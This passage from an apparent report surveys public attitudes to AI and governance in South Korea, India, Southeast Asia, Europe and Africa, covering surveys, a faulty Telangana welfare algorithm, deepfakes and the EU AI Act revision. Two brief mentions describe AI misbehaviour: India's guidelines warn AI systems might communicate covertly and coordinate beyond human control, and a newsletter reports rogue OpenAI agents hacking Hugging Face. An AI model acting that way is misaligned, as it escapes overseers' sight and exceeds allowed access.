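In Pew's spring 2025 survey, only months after the deepfake crisis, the share of South Koreans who were mainly concerned about AI was unusually low for a rich country. The Economics Observatory points out that South Korea and Israel were the only countries where concern did not outweigh excitement.

This is partly because most South Korean respondents chose "equally concerned and excited". Together with those who were mainly concerned, they made up 77 per cent of respondents, compared with about 76 per cent in the median country. Unusually few South Koreans are mainly concerned, but the share who have at least some concern is typical.

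People may also not have thought of deepfakes when Pew asked about AI "in daily life". Someone who blamed the boys, Telegram or the police could be furious about the crimes and still look forward to better translation software. The economic explanation is plausible too, because South Korea makes many of the memory chips AI needs and grew rich by exporting technology. But Americans have an even larger stake in AI and still worry about it. Culture might affect how people answer, since some researchers have found that East Asians choose middle options more often. Censorship is not a convincing explanation, because South Korean unions strike over robots and crowds protest against deepfakes.

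The order of events is good evidence for why particular subjects came up when they did. The research money came two days after the Go match, and the deepfake law came about a month after the discovery of the Telegram groups. Fixed cultural traits can't explain that timing. But the sequence doesn't show that the shocks made South Koreans more afraid of AI overall, because there is no earlier figure to compare with Pew's result. Looking only at memorable scandals also leaves out any that the public ignored. A better test would use a survey that happened to be under way in late August 2024, and compare people interviewed just before the news broke with similar people interviewed just after.

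Similar events can also provoke different reactions in different countries. Schoolboys in Spain and the United States had made sexual deepfakes of classmates before 2024, and those cases caused outrage but not a national crisis on the scale of South Korea's. South Korea had more cases, but it also had a women's movement with years of experience protesting against digital sex crimes, and a bitter political conflict over feminism.

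## India and Southeast Asia: development, jobs and everyday harm

India's government presents AI as a technology for poor families, with benefits that should reach "the last citizen". But a poor family that loses its food ration because of a faulty database may have nobody to take up its cause, unlike South Korea's deepfake victims, who had newspapers, protest groups and a responsive parliament.

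### From "AI for All" to "Innovation over Restraint"

In June 2018 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a national strategy with the slogan "AI for All". It concentrated on health care, farming, education, cities and transport, and described how India would be a "garage" where developing countries would find AI suited to their needs. A follow-up paper in 2021 discussed risks, including wrong decisions that shut people out of public benefits. But in April 2023 the government told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate AI.

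India's government briefly changed course in 2024. That February, weeks before an election, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it answered that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said the answer broke Indian law. The incident prompted India's strictest proposal on AI. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The government backed down after founders complained that this would cripple start-ups. Within days the minister said that start-ups were exempt, and on 15 March a new advisory dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels instead.

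MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) made the preference for growth explicit. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution. The guidelines say India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws cover many risks and voluntary measures can deal with others. A month later, a government statement from the Press Information Bureau (2025) said the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This makes them sound stricter than they are, because guidelines can't forbid anything the law permits.

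The guidelines describe specific dangers that AI poses in India. They warn that AI models that read medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, helping people evade India's ban on sex-selective abortion. They call harmful deepfakes "a growing menace" and note that women suffer most from them. They also propose a national database of AI incidents, so that officials can assess risks using evidence from India. By then, one of the best-documented Indian incidents had been in the courts for years.

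### How a rickshaw puller came to own a car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, Telangana, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Her family had a card that entitled them to rice at one rupee a kilogram, about a fortieth of the market price. The authorities cancelled the card in 2016, left her renewal application unanswered for four years, and rejected it in 2021, saying her husband owned a car. He was a rickshaw puller dying of cancer. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) traces the mistake to an algorithmic system called Samagra Vedika, which had confused her husband, Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

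Telangana built Samagra Vedika in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, to profile people of interest. The state soon applied the system to food cards, and by 2018 to most welfare schemes. The system searches as many as 30 government databases and uses machine learning to decide which records belong to the same person, since spellings of names and addresses vary. If it finds a car, a government job or a shop under what looks like the applicant's name, it marks the family as ineligible. Officials could overrule it only if they supplied reasons and evidence, so accepting its result was easier.

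A local charity helped Bee find the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials admitted the error, then told her that her family earned too much, which was also untrue.

S. Q. Masood, an activist at the charity, took the cancellations to court. The Telangana High Court refused to hear his petition, but in April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancelled cards in person. The judges said that the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute. His lawyer argued that the state had cancelled cards without giving people a hearing, Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reported (a lakh is 100,000). The results up to July 2022, the latest available when the investigation appeared, were:

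| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cards that the court ordered officials to check | about 1,900,000 |
| Applications for a new check | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
| Applications approved | 15,471 |

Officials approved 7.5 per cent of the applications they processed. At that rate, the full set of applications would include about 37,000 wrongly excluded households. The true number could be higher, because some families may not have known they could apply, and because officials often sided with the algorithm even when people brought proof. Not all the errors can be blamed on software, because the state cancelled 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, and Samagra Vedika did not exist for the first two years of that period.

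Jayesh Ranjan, the Telangana official in charge of information technology, called the new method transparent. He said the old system of home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, which is a serious argument given the long history of theft from Indian welfare schemes. But the state refused to release the source code, saying that the company that wrote it had rights over it. David Nolan of Amnesty International said that a government has to justify the cost of a system like this by finding fraud, which gives it a reason to tolerate more false accusations.

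The High Court ruled in November 2023 that another excluded woman, Maher Bee, was eligible for a card whenever the state next issued them. Two months later, the state was inviting new applications and assessing them with the same system, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Bismillah Bee was still waiting. The Reporters' Collective found that a government database in the northern state of Haryana had wrongly listed thousands of people as dead, and they lost their pensions.

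These harms are accidents and violations of rights, and they have little to do with how advanced the AI is. MeitY's incident database might miss them because it would rely on reports from organisations and individuals. Telangana described its system as highly accurate, and people like Bee often don't know that an algorithm was involved.

### Fake politicians and vanishing office jobs

In India's 2024 general election, parties openly used AI for much of their campaigning. They cloned leaders' voices for phone calls to voters, and a Tamil party recreated M. Karunanidhi, a leader who had died in 2018, to praise his son's government. Deceptive fakes also spread, including videos in which the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to criticise Modi. However, the fake that led to the most prominent arrests, a video in which the home minister appeared to promise to abolish quotas for disadvantaged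 castes, was made with ordinary editing, so Indians who say they fear deepfakes may be thinking of videos like this. In February 2026 the government required platforms to label AI-made content and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. Digital rights groups objected that the short deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful criticism too.

Job losses from AI threaten a different class of people. India's software-services companies grew by doing programming and office work for foreign clients at lower wages, and AI now does much of that work for even less. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of these companies, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and said AI was not the reason. That October NITI Aayog warned that employment in technology services could fall from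 at least 7.5 million in 2023 to 6 million in 2031, but said AI could create up to 4 million new jobs if India trained people quickly enough. The guidelines, published a month later, mention the jobs that AI's productivity gains could create.

### Who in India talks about catastrophe

Indian officials acknowledge the risk of losing control of AI but seldom dwell on it. India signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and MeitY's guidelines list loss of control among six main kinds of risk. They mention that AI systems might communicate covertly and work together in ways humans can't control. They propose human review of critical decisions, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for review, as in high-speed trading. The guidelines also report that some experts expect AI to outperform humans in scientific research within a decade, and raise the question of what that would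 mean for governance. They recommend more foresight research, but no limits on how capable a system may become. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Modi acknowledged that some people worry about machines surpassing human intelligence, and replied that only humans hold the key to their future.

Several prominent Indian founders have focused on issues other than human extinction. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, has argued that India should leave building giant models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on using them. Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of the taxi company Ola, said that foreign firms that turn Indian data into AI and sell it back to Indians resemble the East India Company, which once ruled much of the country. But at least one well-known founder, Vijay Shekhar Sharma of the payments company Paytm, reacted with alarm in July 2023 to a post in which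 OpenAI said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. He added that he was already concerned about the power that a few people and countries had accumulated.

Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has worked on both kinds of problem. He chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines and represented India on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which covers loss of control. But much of the distinctively Indian research is about unfairness. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers and activists who work on India. They concluded that Western methods for detecting bias work poorly there, partly because data often leave out poor people. They also concluded that AI inspires "unquestioning aspiration" in India, which is less true now than it may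 have been in 2021.

### Why Indians became more nervous

Ipsos found that nervousness among Indians rose sharply between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. Telangana's cancellations came years too early to explain the rise, and the cuts at Tata Consultancy Services came a few months too late, although the big software companies had already slowed their hiring. Election fakes are a more plausible explanation, because most of the campaign took place after Ipsos had begun its 2024 interviews. In October 2024 Modi also warned in his monthly radio broadcast of "digital arrest" frauds, in which callers pose as police officers on video. Few of these frauds needed AI, but they gave people a reason to distrust what they saw on a screen.

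Indians may also have become more familiar with AI. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reported on a survey by the research firm Forrester in which about 95 per cent of urban Indians said they knew about AI, compared with 65 per cent of Australians. In India's big cities, 45 per cent considered it a serious threat to society, compared with 36 per cent in Australia and 28 per cent in Singapore. A Forrester analyst attributed the concern to a partial understanding of how AI works. That may be true of some people, but a programmer who fears for her job could understand AI well.

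Indians stayed enthusiastic about AI even as they grew more nervous. In December 2024, between the two Ipsos surveys, YouGov found that 30 per cent of Indians were excited about AI's growing role in life, the highest share in 17 markets. YouGov's Indian sample was made up of city dwellers, who have the most to gain from AI but also hold the office jobs it threatens. Ipsos could test whether job fears caused the rise in nervousness by comparing occupations. If they did, the rise should be steepest among graduates and office workers, whereas a rise caused by fear of fraud should be more even.

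### Southeast Asia's several answers

Southeast Asians can look like some of the world's most hopeful people about AI or some of its most worried, depending on the survey. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, about 80 per cent of Indonesians and Thais agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. But *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2021 World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducted in 121 countries, and found the region less optimistic than the world as a whole. Only 33 per cent of Southeast Asians expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent worldwide. In Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia, more people expected harm than help.

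ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and may have changed people's minds. The World Risk Poll also described "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", which sounds more alarming than the other survey's "products and services". The surveys reached different people, too. In the World Risk Poll, 53 per cent of Southeast Asians with higher education expected AI to help, but only 26 per cent of those with primary education did. An online panel with many graduates would have looked optimistic even in 2021.

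People are most worried when asked about their own jobs. Gallup International, a polling network separate from Gallup, asked people whether they were worried that AI could replace their job. The share who were worried minus the share who were not was −9 points worldwide but +27 in Southeast Asia, according to The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026). The figure was +61 in the Philippines, where call centres are a major employer, +36 in Indonesia, +9 in Malaysia and only +2 in Thailand. People in emerging economies were generally more anxious about their jobs than people in advanced ones, even though they tend to trust AI more.

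Workers sounded calmer in Milieu Insight's *The Human Edge in AI and Work*, a survey of 3,000 people in the region. 53 per cent were concerned about over-dependence on AI and 34 per cent about job loss, but only 10 per cent believed AI would replace their role entirely. "Over-dependence" here means workers relying too much on the tool, not their country relying on foreign suppliers.

### Scams, forgeries and other people's models

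The region's fraud problem predates AI. Criminal groups run large compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where many of the workers are victims of trafficking. AI helps these groups translate messages and fake faces and voices more convincingly. In January 2025 Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, said she had received a message that sounded like another Southeast Asian leader asking for a donation. She became suspicious only when the sender named a bank account outside that leader's country.

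Members of the region's elite share the concern about fraud. The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveyed 2,008 officials, academics, businesspeople, journalists and activists for *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026). When asked to pick their government's top three geopolitical concerns from a list of eight, 51.4 per cent chose global scam operations, compared with 51.9 per cent for President Trump's leadership and 48.2 per cent for aggression in the South China Sea. AI was not on the list, so the survey can't show how officials rank it, but it does show that they see scams as a matter of international politics. Respondents were hopeful about digital trade, with 44.8 per cent expecting a planned regional agreement to raise digital skills and trade significantly.

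Before Indonesia's 2024 election, a politician from the Golkar party posted a video in which an AI-generated Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, urged people to vote. In a fake recording from April 2024, the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., appeared to order his forces to act against China, at a time when Philippine and Chinese ships were clashing at sea. Such a recording could start an armed conflict if China believed it.

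Most countries in the region also rely on AI from the United States or China. According to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system in May 2025 that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that discourages preferential cooperation with countries that threaten American interests. Breaking the terms could bring back tariffs of 24 per cent. Chinese models are cheap and open to modification, which attracts governments that want to adapt AI to local languages. Southeast Asians speak more than 1,000 languages, most of which barely appear in AI training data.

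### Voluntary guides, Vietnam's law and the Grok blocks

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which all eleven countries in the region belong, published a guide to AI ethics and governance in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI a year later. Both are voluntary. European officials had lobbied for binding rules like their own, but ASEAN works by consensus, and a single strict law would have suited few of its members. They range from Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, to Timor-Leste, where about a third of people used the internet in 2023.

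In December 2025 Vietnam passed the region's first comprehensive AI law, which began to take effect in March 2026. The law follows the European model in sorting AI systems by risk, but uses fewer categories and adds the emphasis on innovation found in Japanese and South Korean policy. Thailand began drafting a law on the European model in 2023, then set it aside for two years because it did not suit local conditions. Fulcrum reports that Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei have kept to voluntary frameworks. Vietnam, a one-party state, therefore has the most binding rules, so a country's willingness to regulate AI companies is weak evidence of how freely its citizens can criticise them.

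Indonesia and Malaysia had no AI law in January 2026, but they acted faster than governments that had one after users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs. On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator said that X had relied too heavily on users to report abuse. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised safeguards.

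Governments across very different cultures objected to the same harm, and differed mainly in how they responded. Indonesia and Malaysia, which have Muslim majorities and strict laws on pornography, blocked Grok, but so did the mainly Catholic Philippines. India ordered X to fix the problem within 72 hours, and Britain and the European Union investigated. Indonesia and Malaysia already had broad powers to block websites, which they have also used against gambling, pornography and political content. They also had little AI investment from Grok's owner to lose.

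### Singapore and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore is more involved than its neighbours in research on the most advanced AI systems. On 26 April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China, to agree on what AI safety research should study first. Two weeks later they published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2025). A second meeting led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which includes a section on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI and pays more attention to AI agents. The participants agreed on research questions, which is much easier than agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is or what governments should ban.

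Max Tegmark, an American physicist who helped write the first document, explained that Singapore gets along with both the United States and China and knows it won't build the most powerful AI itself, so it wants the countries that will to talk to each other. In a survey for *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Singapore residents trusted their own government, universities and armed forces to oversee AI but had little confidence in the United States or China.

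### Trust in government or culture?

Culture does not explain the region's optimism well. Thailand and Cambodia are both mainly Theravada Buddhist, but in the World Risk Poll 49 per cent of Thais expected AI to help, among the highest shares in the region, while Cambodians were more likely to expect harm. Indonesians were pessimistic in one survey and enthusiastic in the other, although their traditions did not change between 2021 and 2025. Income does not explain the optimism well either, since Malaysians are richer than Thais and Vietnamese but were less optimistic than both.

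Trust in government is a somewhat better explanation for optimism about AI. Roupakia and colleagues report that, worldwide, 39 per cent of people who thought their government cared "a lot" about their wellbeing expected AI to help, compared with 29 per cent of those who thought it did not care at all. But the gap between people with higher and primary education was 22 points, more than twice as large. Trust may also come partly from the same good experiences that make people optimistic about technology, and in Vietnam, where critics of the state go to prison, some people probably answer questions about the government cautiously.

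*Attitude Toward AI Use*, by ISCA, Singapore's institute of accountants, notes that 58 per cent of Singaporeans feel anxious about AI, although their trust in the government to regulate it is far above the global average. That trust may make them more willing to use a technology that worries them. Indonesians' trust in their government is almost as high, but harder to interpret. Ipsos measured it in the spring of 2025, mostly among people with internet access, and that August Indonesians protested across the country against their politicians and burned down regional parliament buildings.

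## Europe: rights, precaution and competitiveness in the making of law

Vietnam took the idea of sorting AI systems by risk from the European Union's AI Act. EU lawmakers negotiated that law for three years, then began revising it before most of it applied. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree to them. These institutions and the companies and campaign groups that lobbied them disagreed openly about AI, so their drafts, votes and press releases record European arguments in unusual detail.

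### Rights and precaution before AI

Europeans were passing laws to protect people from computers long before modern AI. The West German state of Hesse adopted the world's first data protection law in 1970. In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a French plan to link government files through one number per citizen. The outcry led to a 1978 data protection law, which also barred courts from judging people's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and held that people have a right, based on human dignity, to decide how others use their data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a limited right to refuse important decisions made entirely by machines.

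Writers often attribute Europe's concern with privacy to memories of Nazi and communist surveillance. That may be true of Germany, but Sweden, which lived under neither regime, passed the first national data protection law in 1973.

The European approach also relies on precaution, the idea that a government may restrict something that could do serious harm before scientists have established how harmful it is. The idea came from West German environmental policy in the 1970s. The GDPR applies similar reasoning to data by requiring organisations to assess the risks of their most intrusive processing before they begin. Critics reply that delay can also do harm, for instance when a hospital goes without software that would have found a tumour. India's principle of "Innovation over Restraint" puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction.

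A Dutch scandal strengthened the case for checking systems in advance. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Similar errors led families in Telangana to lose their ration cards. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

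### How powerful models entered the law

The Act ranks uses of AI by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights:

- Unacceptable risk: the law bans the use, as with social scoring.
- High risk: companies may sell systems for hiring, marking exams or border control, but must test and document them and make human oversight possible.
- Limited risk: users must be told that they are dealing with a chatbot, for example.
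- Minimal risk: the law adds no duties for things like spam filters.

This ranking suits software with one purpose. The same large language model can write a poem or reject a job applicant, so it has no obvious place in the ranking. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on such general-purpose models, but Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes.

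The European Parliament and some national governments disagreed about how strict the AI Act should be. In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of foundation models and for a ban on live face recognition in public places. Rights groups had campaigned for both. More than 150 executives, including some from Siemens and Airbus, warned in an open letter that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead of binding duties. France had a promising developer in Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

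Under the compromise of December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models have some duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It refers to loss of control only indirectly, in a passage of the preamble about alignment with human intent. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists loss of control explicitly, along with cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination, by contrast, had been central to the law from the start.

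### The competitiveness argument

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He partly blamed complicated digital rules, but also called for at least 750 billion euros a year in extra investment. A year later he urged the EU to pause the rules on high-risk AI. By then the Commission had withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

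Business groups took up the argument. Manufacturers' machines already had to pass safety checks under other laws, and DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimated that avoiding a second assessment would save a typical smaller firm up to 600,000 euros in its first year. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the technology industry, based this figure on a study by the German AI Association and an institute linked to a venture capital firm, both of which have an interest in lighter rules. DIGITALEUROPE also cited a projection from July 2021, well before the law was final, that the Act would reduce AI investment by nearly 20 per cent.

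Europe attracts less than a tenth of the world's AI investment, according to DIGITALEUROPE. The AI Act can't have caused most of this gap, because Europe was already behind in 2021 and the Act's costliest duties don't apply yet. But investors may have reacted to the rules in advance, and the GDPR has applied for much longer.

### The omnibus and the votes

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Shortly before, in Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, 127 civil society groups and trade unions had called the planned changes to EU digital law a covert attempt to dismantle Europe's strongest protections. An officer of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, gave Euronews (2025) the example of a biased model denying someone a loan without the person ever knowing it.

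The delay also had a practical reason. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following official technical standards, but the bodies writing them had missed two deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, European Parliament Research notes.

Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. It wanted less stringent duties for products that other safety laws already covered, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket". But the Council at first rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). In 2023 Parliament had been stricter than the Council. European traditions had hardly changed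 in those three years, but an election had moved Parliament to the right.

Talks broke down in late April. heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* named Siemens and Bosch among the companies the exemption was meant to protect. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), a Green negotiator accused the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) of a "German EPP coup together with the far right". On 7 May the two sides agreed to exempt machinery but not medical devices or toys. After the scandal over Grok, they also banned "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

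In the final vote on 16 June, 423 members were in favour, 57 against and 174 abstained, according to European Parliament's *AI Act*. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows how far national delegations differed:

| Members from | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Germany | 73% | 12% | 14% |
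| Poland | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 6% | 44% |
| France | 10% | 12% | 78% |

The French figure doesn't represent a single French view of AI. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reported that the nationalist Patriots for Europe refused to support the compromise, and that most French liberals and socialists abstained too. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that, across Europe, the right-wing Conservatives and Reformists abstained because they thought the simplification did not go far enough. Three-quarters of the Left group voted against the law, and three-quarters of the Greens voted for it. Members could not reject the delay without also rejecting the ban on nudifier apps, so a vote in favour is weak evidence of what a member thought about the delay.

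### The law in December 2026

The revision took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Ombudsman Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026). The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans, such as the one on social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement against model developers |
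| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudifier apps, and machine-readable labels from AI generators already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The duties on the most powerful models, which were added late, are therefore in force, but the high-risk rules at the centre of the original proposal are not.

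EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, points out in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the delay gives companies a reason to launch high-risk systems early, because a system on the market before December 2027 may escape the full duties unless its maker substantially modifies it. EDRi also objects to a weaker public register. A company that decides its system is not high-risk, although the system is used in a high-risk area, must still register it but no longer has to publish its reasons. The Commission had wanted to abolish this registration. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* calls the outcome harmful but credits civil society with averting many of the worst changes.

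Firms were not satisfied either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association called the postponement the "bare minimum", according to Bracy, and DIGITALEUROPE complained that makers of medical devices still face two sets of rules. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

The two sides often have different harms in mind. Evidence about accidents would not settle their dispute over machinery, for example. Parliament says that other safety law must protect workers' health and safety equally well. EDRi replies that a machine can be physically safe and still monitor workers, set their pace or treat them unfairly, and that machinery law was not designed for these problems.

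### Loss of control, British security and the Pope

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a warning about human extinction from AI in her yearly address to Parliament in 2023. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* that in September 2026 she called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring leading American AI developers together to discuss the risks. She also said that Europe could get the greatest value from the most advanced AI without developing it, though a year earlier the Commission had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Europe gives up relatively little by calling for a slower pace, because most of the companies that would have to slow down are American or Chinese.

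Events in 2026 also gave Europeans new reasons to worry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, cited a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where these affected the EU. In an open letter, three civil society organisations, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the rules on advanced models fully, if necessary by removing models from the market. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, so it may give such appeals more prominence than they have in Brussels generally.

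Members of Parliament have begun to talk this way too. In an October debate, several compared AI's dangers to those of nuclear weapons (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Commission nevertheless defended withdrawing the liability directive, which the Italian socialist Brando Benifei wants to replace (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

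In Britain, which left the EU in 2020 and has no equivalent of the AI Act, officials talk more about security. The government hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023 and founded an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would study dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on free speech. But the British public has also protested about fairness, as in August 2020, when an algorithm lowered many pupils' predicted exam grades and the government abandoned the results within days of their publication. Official discussion in Britain may therefore reflect the institutions the state has built more than the public's fears.

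Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He asks for rules rather than a ban, according to Social Europe, an online political magazine. In October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. Leo's language of dignity is familiar to European lawmakers because dignity is the subject of the first article of both the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Sharing that language does not commit them to a particular policy. The EPP, which has Christian Democratic roots, supported the omnibus almost unanimously.

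### Undecided citizens and organised interests

Many Europeans have no firm opinion of AI. In 2026 the polling organisation Mandate questioned nearly 14,000 people in seven European countries, Britain and the United States. Social Europe reports that 46 per cent of Britons thought AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35 per cent of people in the continental countries. In Germany, 41 per cent gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, as did 45 per cent in Hungary and Italy, with Poland and France in between. Left-wing voters mostly saw AI as harmful in Britain but were mostly positive or neutral in Hungary, Poland and Spain.

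Experience with AI doesn't obviously explain the British gloom, since only 37 per cent of Britons used a chatbot every week, compared with 65 per cent of Spaniards. People may avoid AI because they dislike it, or see fewer of its benefits because they don't use it. The question about present effects also doesn't measure fears for the future. Half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, although many gave Mandate no clear verdict on its present effects.

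Legislative records over-represent people backed by an organisation. More than 50 business associations supported DIGITALEUROPE's campaign on machinery, and EDRi complains that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry when it prepared the omnibus. Rights groups speak for people whom AI may harm, but those people did not elect them. An asylum seeker assessed by software at the border has no vote in European elections, and a job applicant who never learns that an algorithm rejected her has no reason to write to her representative. Lawmakers also settled the final text in closed negotiations, so the public record contains the positions each side announced but little about what each side conceded.

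## Africa and Latin America: case studies of labour, land and data

Rights groups in Brussels mostly speak on behalf of people whom AI may harm, but in Kenya and Chile some of those people have gone to court themselves.

Governments in Africa and Latin America mostly warn that their countries will be left out of AI. They argue that without computing power, trained people and data in local languages, their countries will have to buy AI on other countries' terms or go without it. Workers, residents and many academics warn that foreign companies are exploiting their countries by taking cheap labour, land, water and data and keeping most of the profit.

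Both arguments can be true, since a Kenyan who labels images for an American company has a place in the AI industry and may still get a bad deal from it. But the arguments favour different policies. A government that fears being left out will offer companies easy terms, while one that fears exploitation will bargain harder and risk losing the investment.

### Data colonialism and its critics

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias gave the second argument its best-known theory, data colonialism, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that technology companies now claim people's messages, movements and habits as colonisers once claimed land, as if they belonged to nobody. The companies collect this material on terms that users can't negotiate, and describe the result as progress. Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism lacks the mass violence of the older kind,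 but say that it serves the same purpose of taking what belongs to others. Their theory applies to users in London as much as to those in Lagos.

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western technology monopolies use algorithms to seek the kind of control that colonial powers took by force. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map where Africans live, which the company presented as humanitarian work and which gave it authority over knowledge about the continent. She also criticised Africans in the technology industry who talk of "mining" people for data.

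Critics object that the comparison overlooks local choices. Kenya's government invites outsourcing companies, and Chile's government wrote its own rules on data centres, so blaming a foreign coloniser understates both governments' responsibility. The comparison can also obscure benefits. The anthropologist Payal Arora argues in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024) that young people in poorer countries often have good reasons to be optimistic about technology, and that Western academics tend to dismiss this optimism.

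Defenders of the term "colonialism" can reply that colonial powers also relied on local partners, and that a choice between a bad job and no job is not very free. The term probably can't settle this dispute, so it is more useful to ask who set the terms in a particular case, who kept the gains, and whether anyone could refuse.

### Data work in Nairobi

AI models learn partly from examples that people prepare. Data labellers outline pedestrians in photographs, rate chatbots' answers or mark passages of text as violent. Content moderators decide which posts a platform should remove. Odongo points out in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that this work also helps to train the platforms' algorithms. Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, hired people in Nairobi for both kinds of work.

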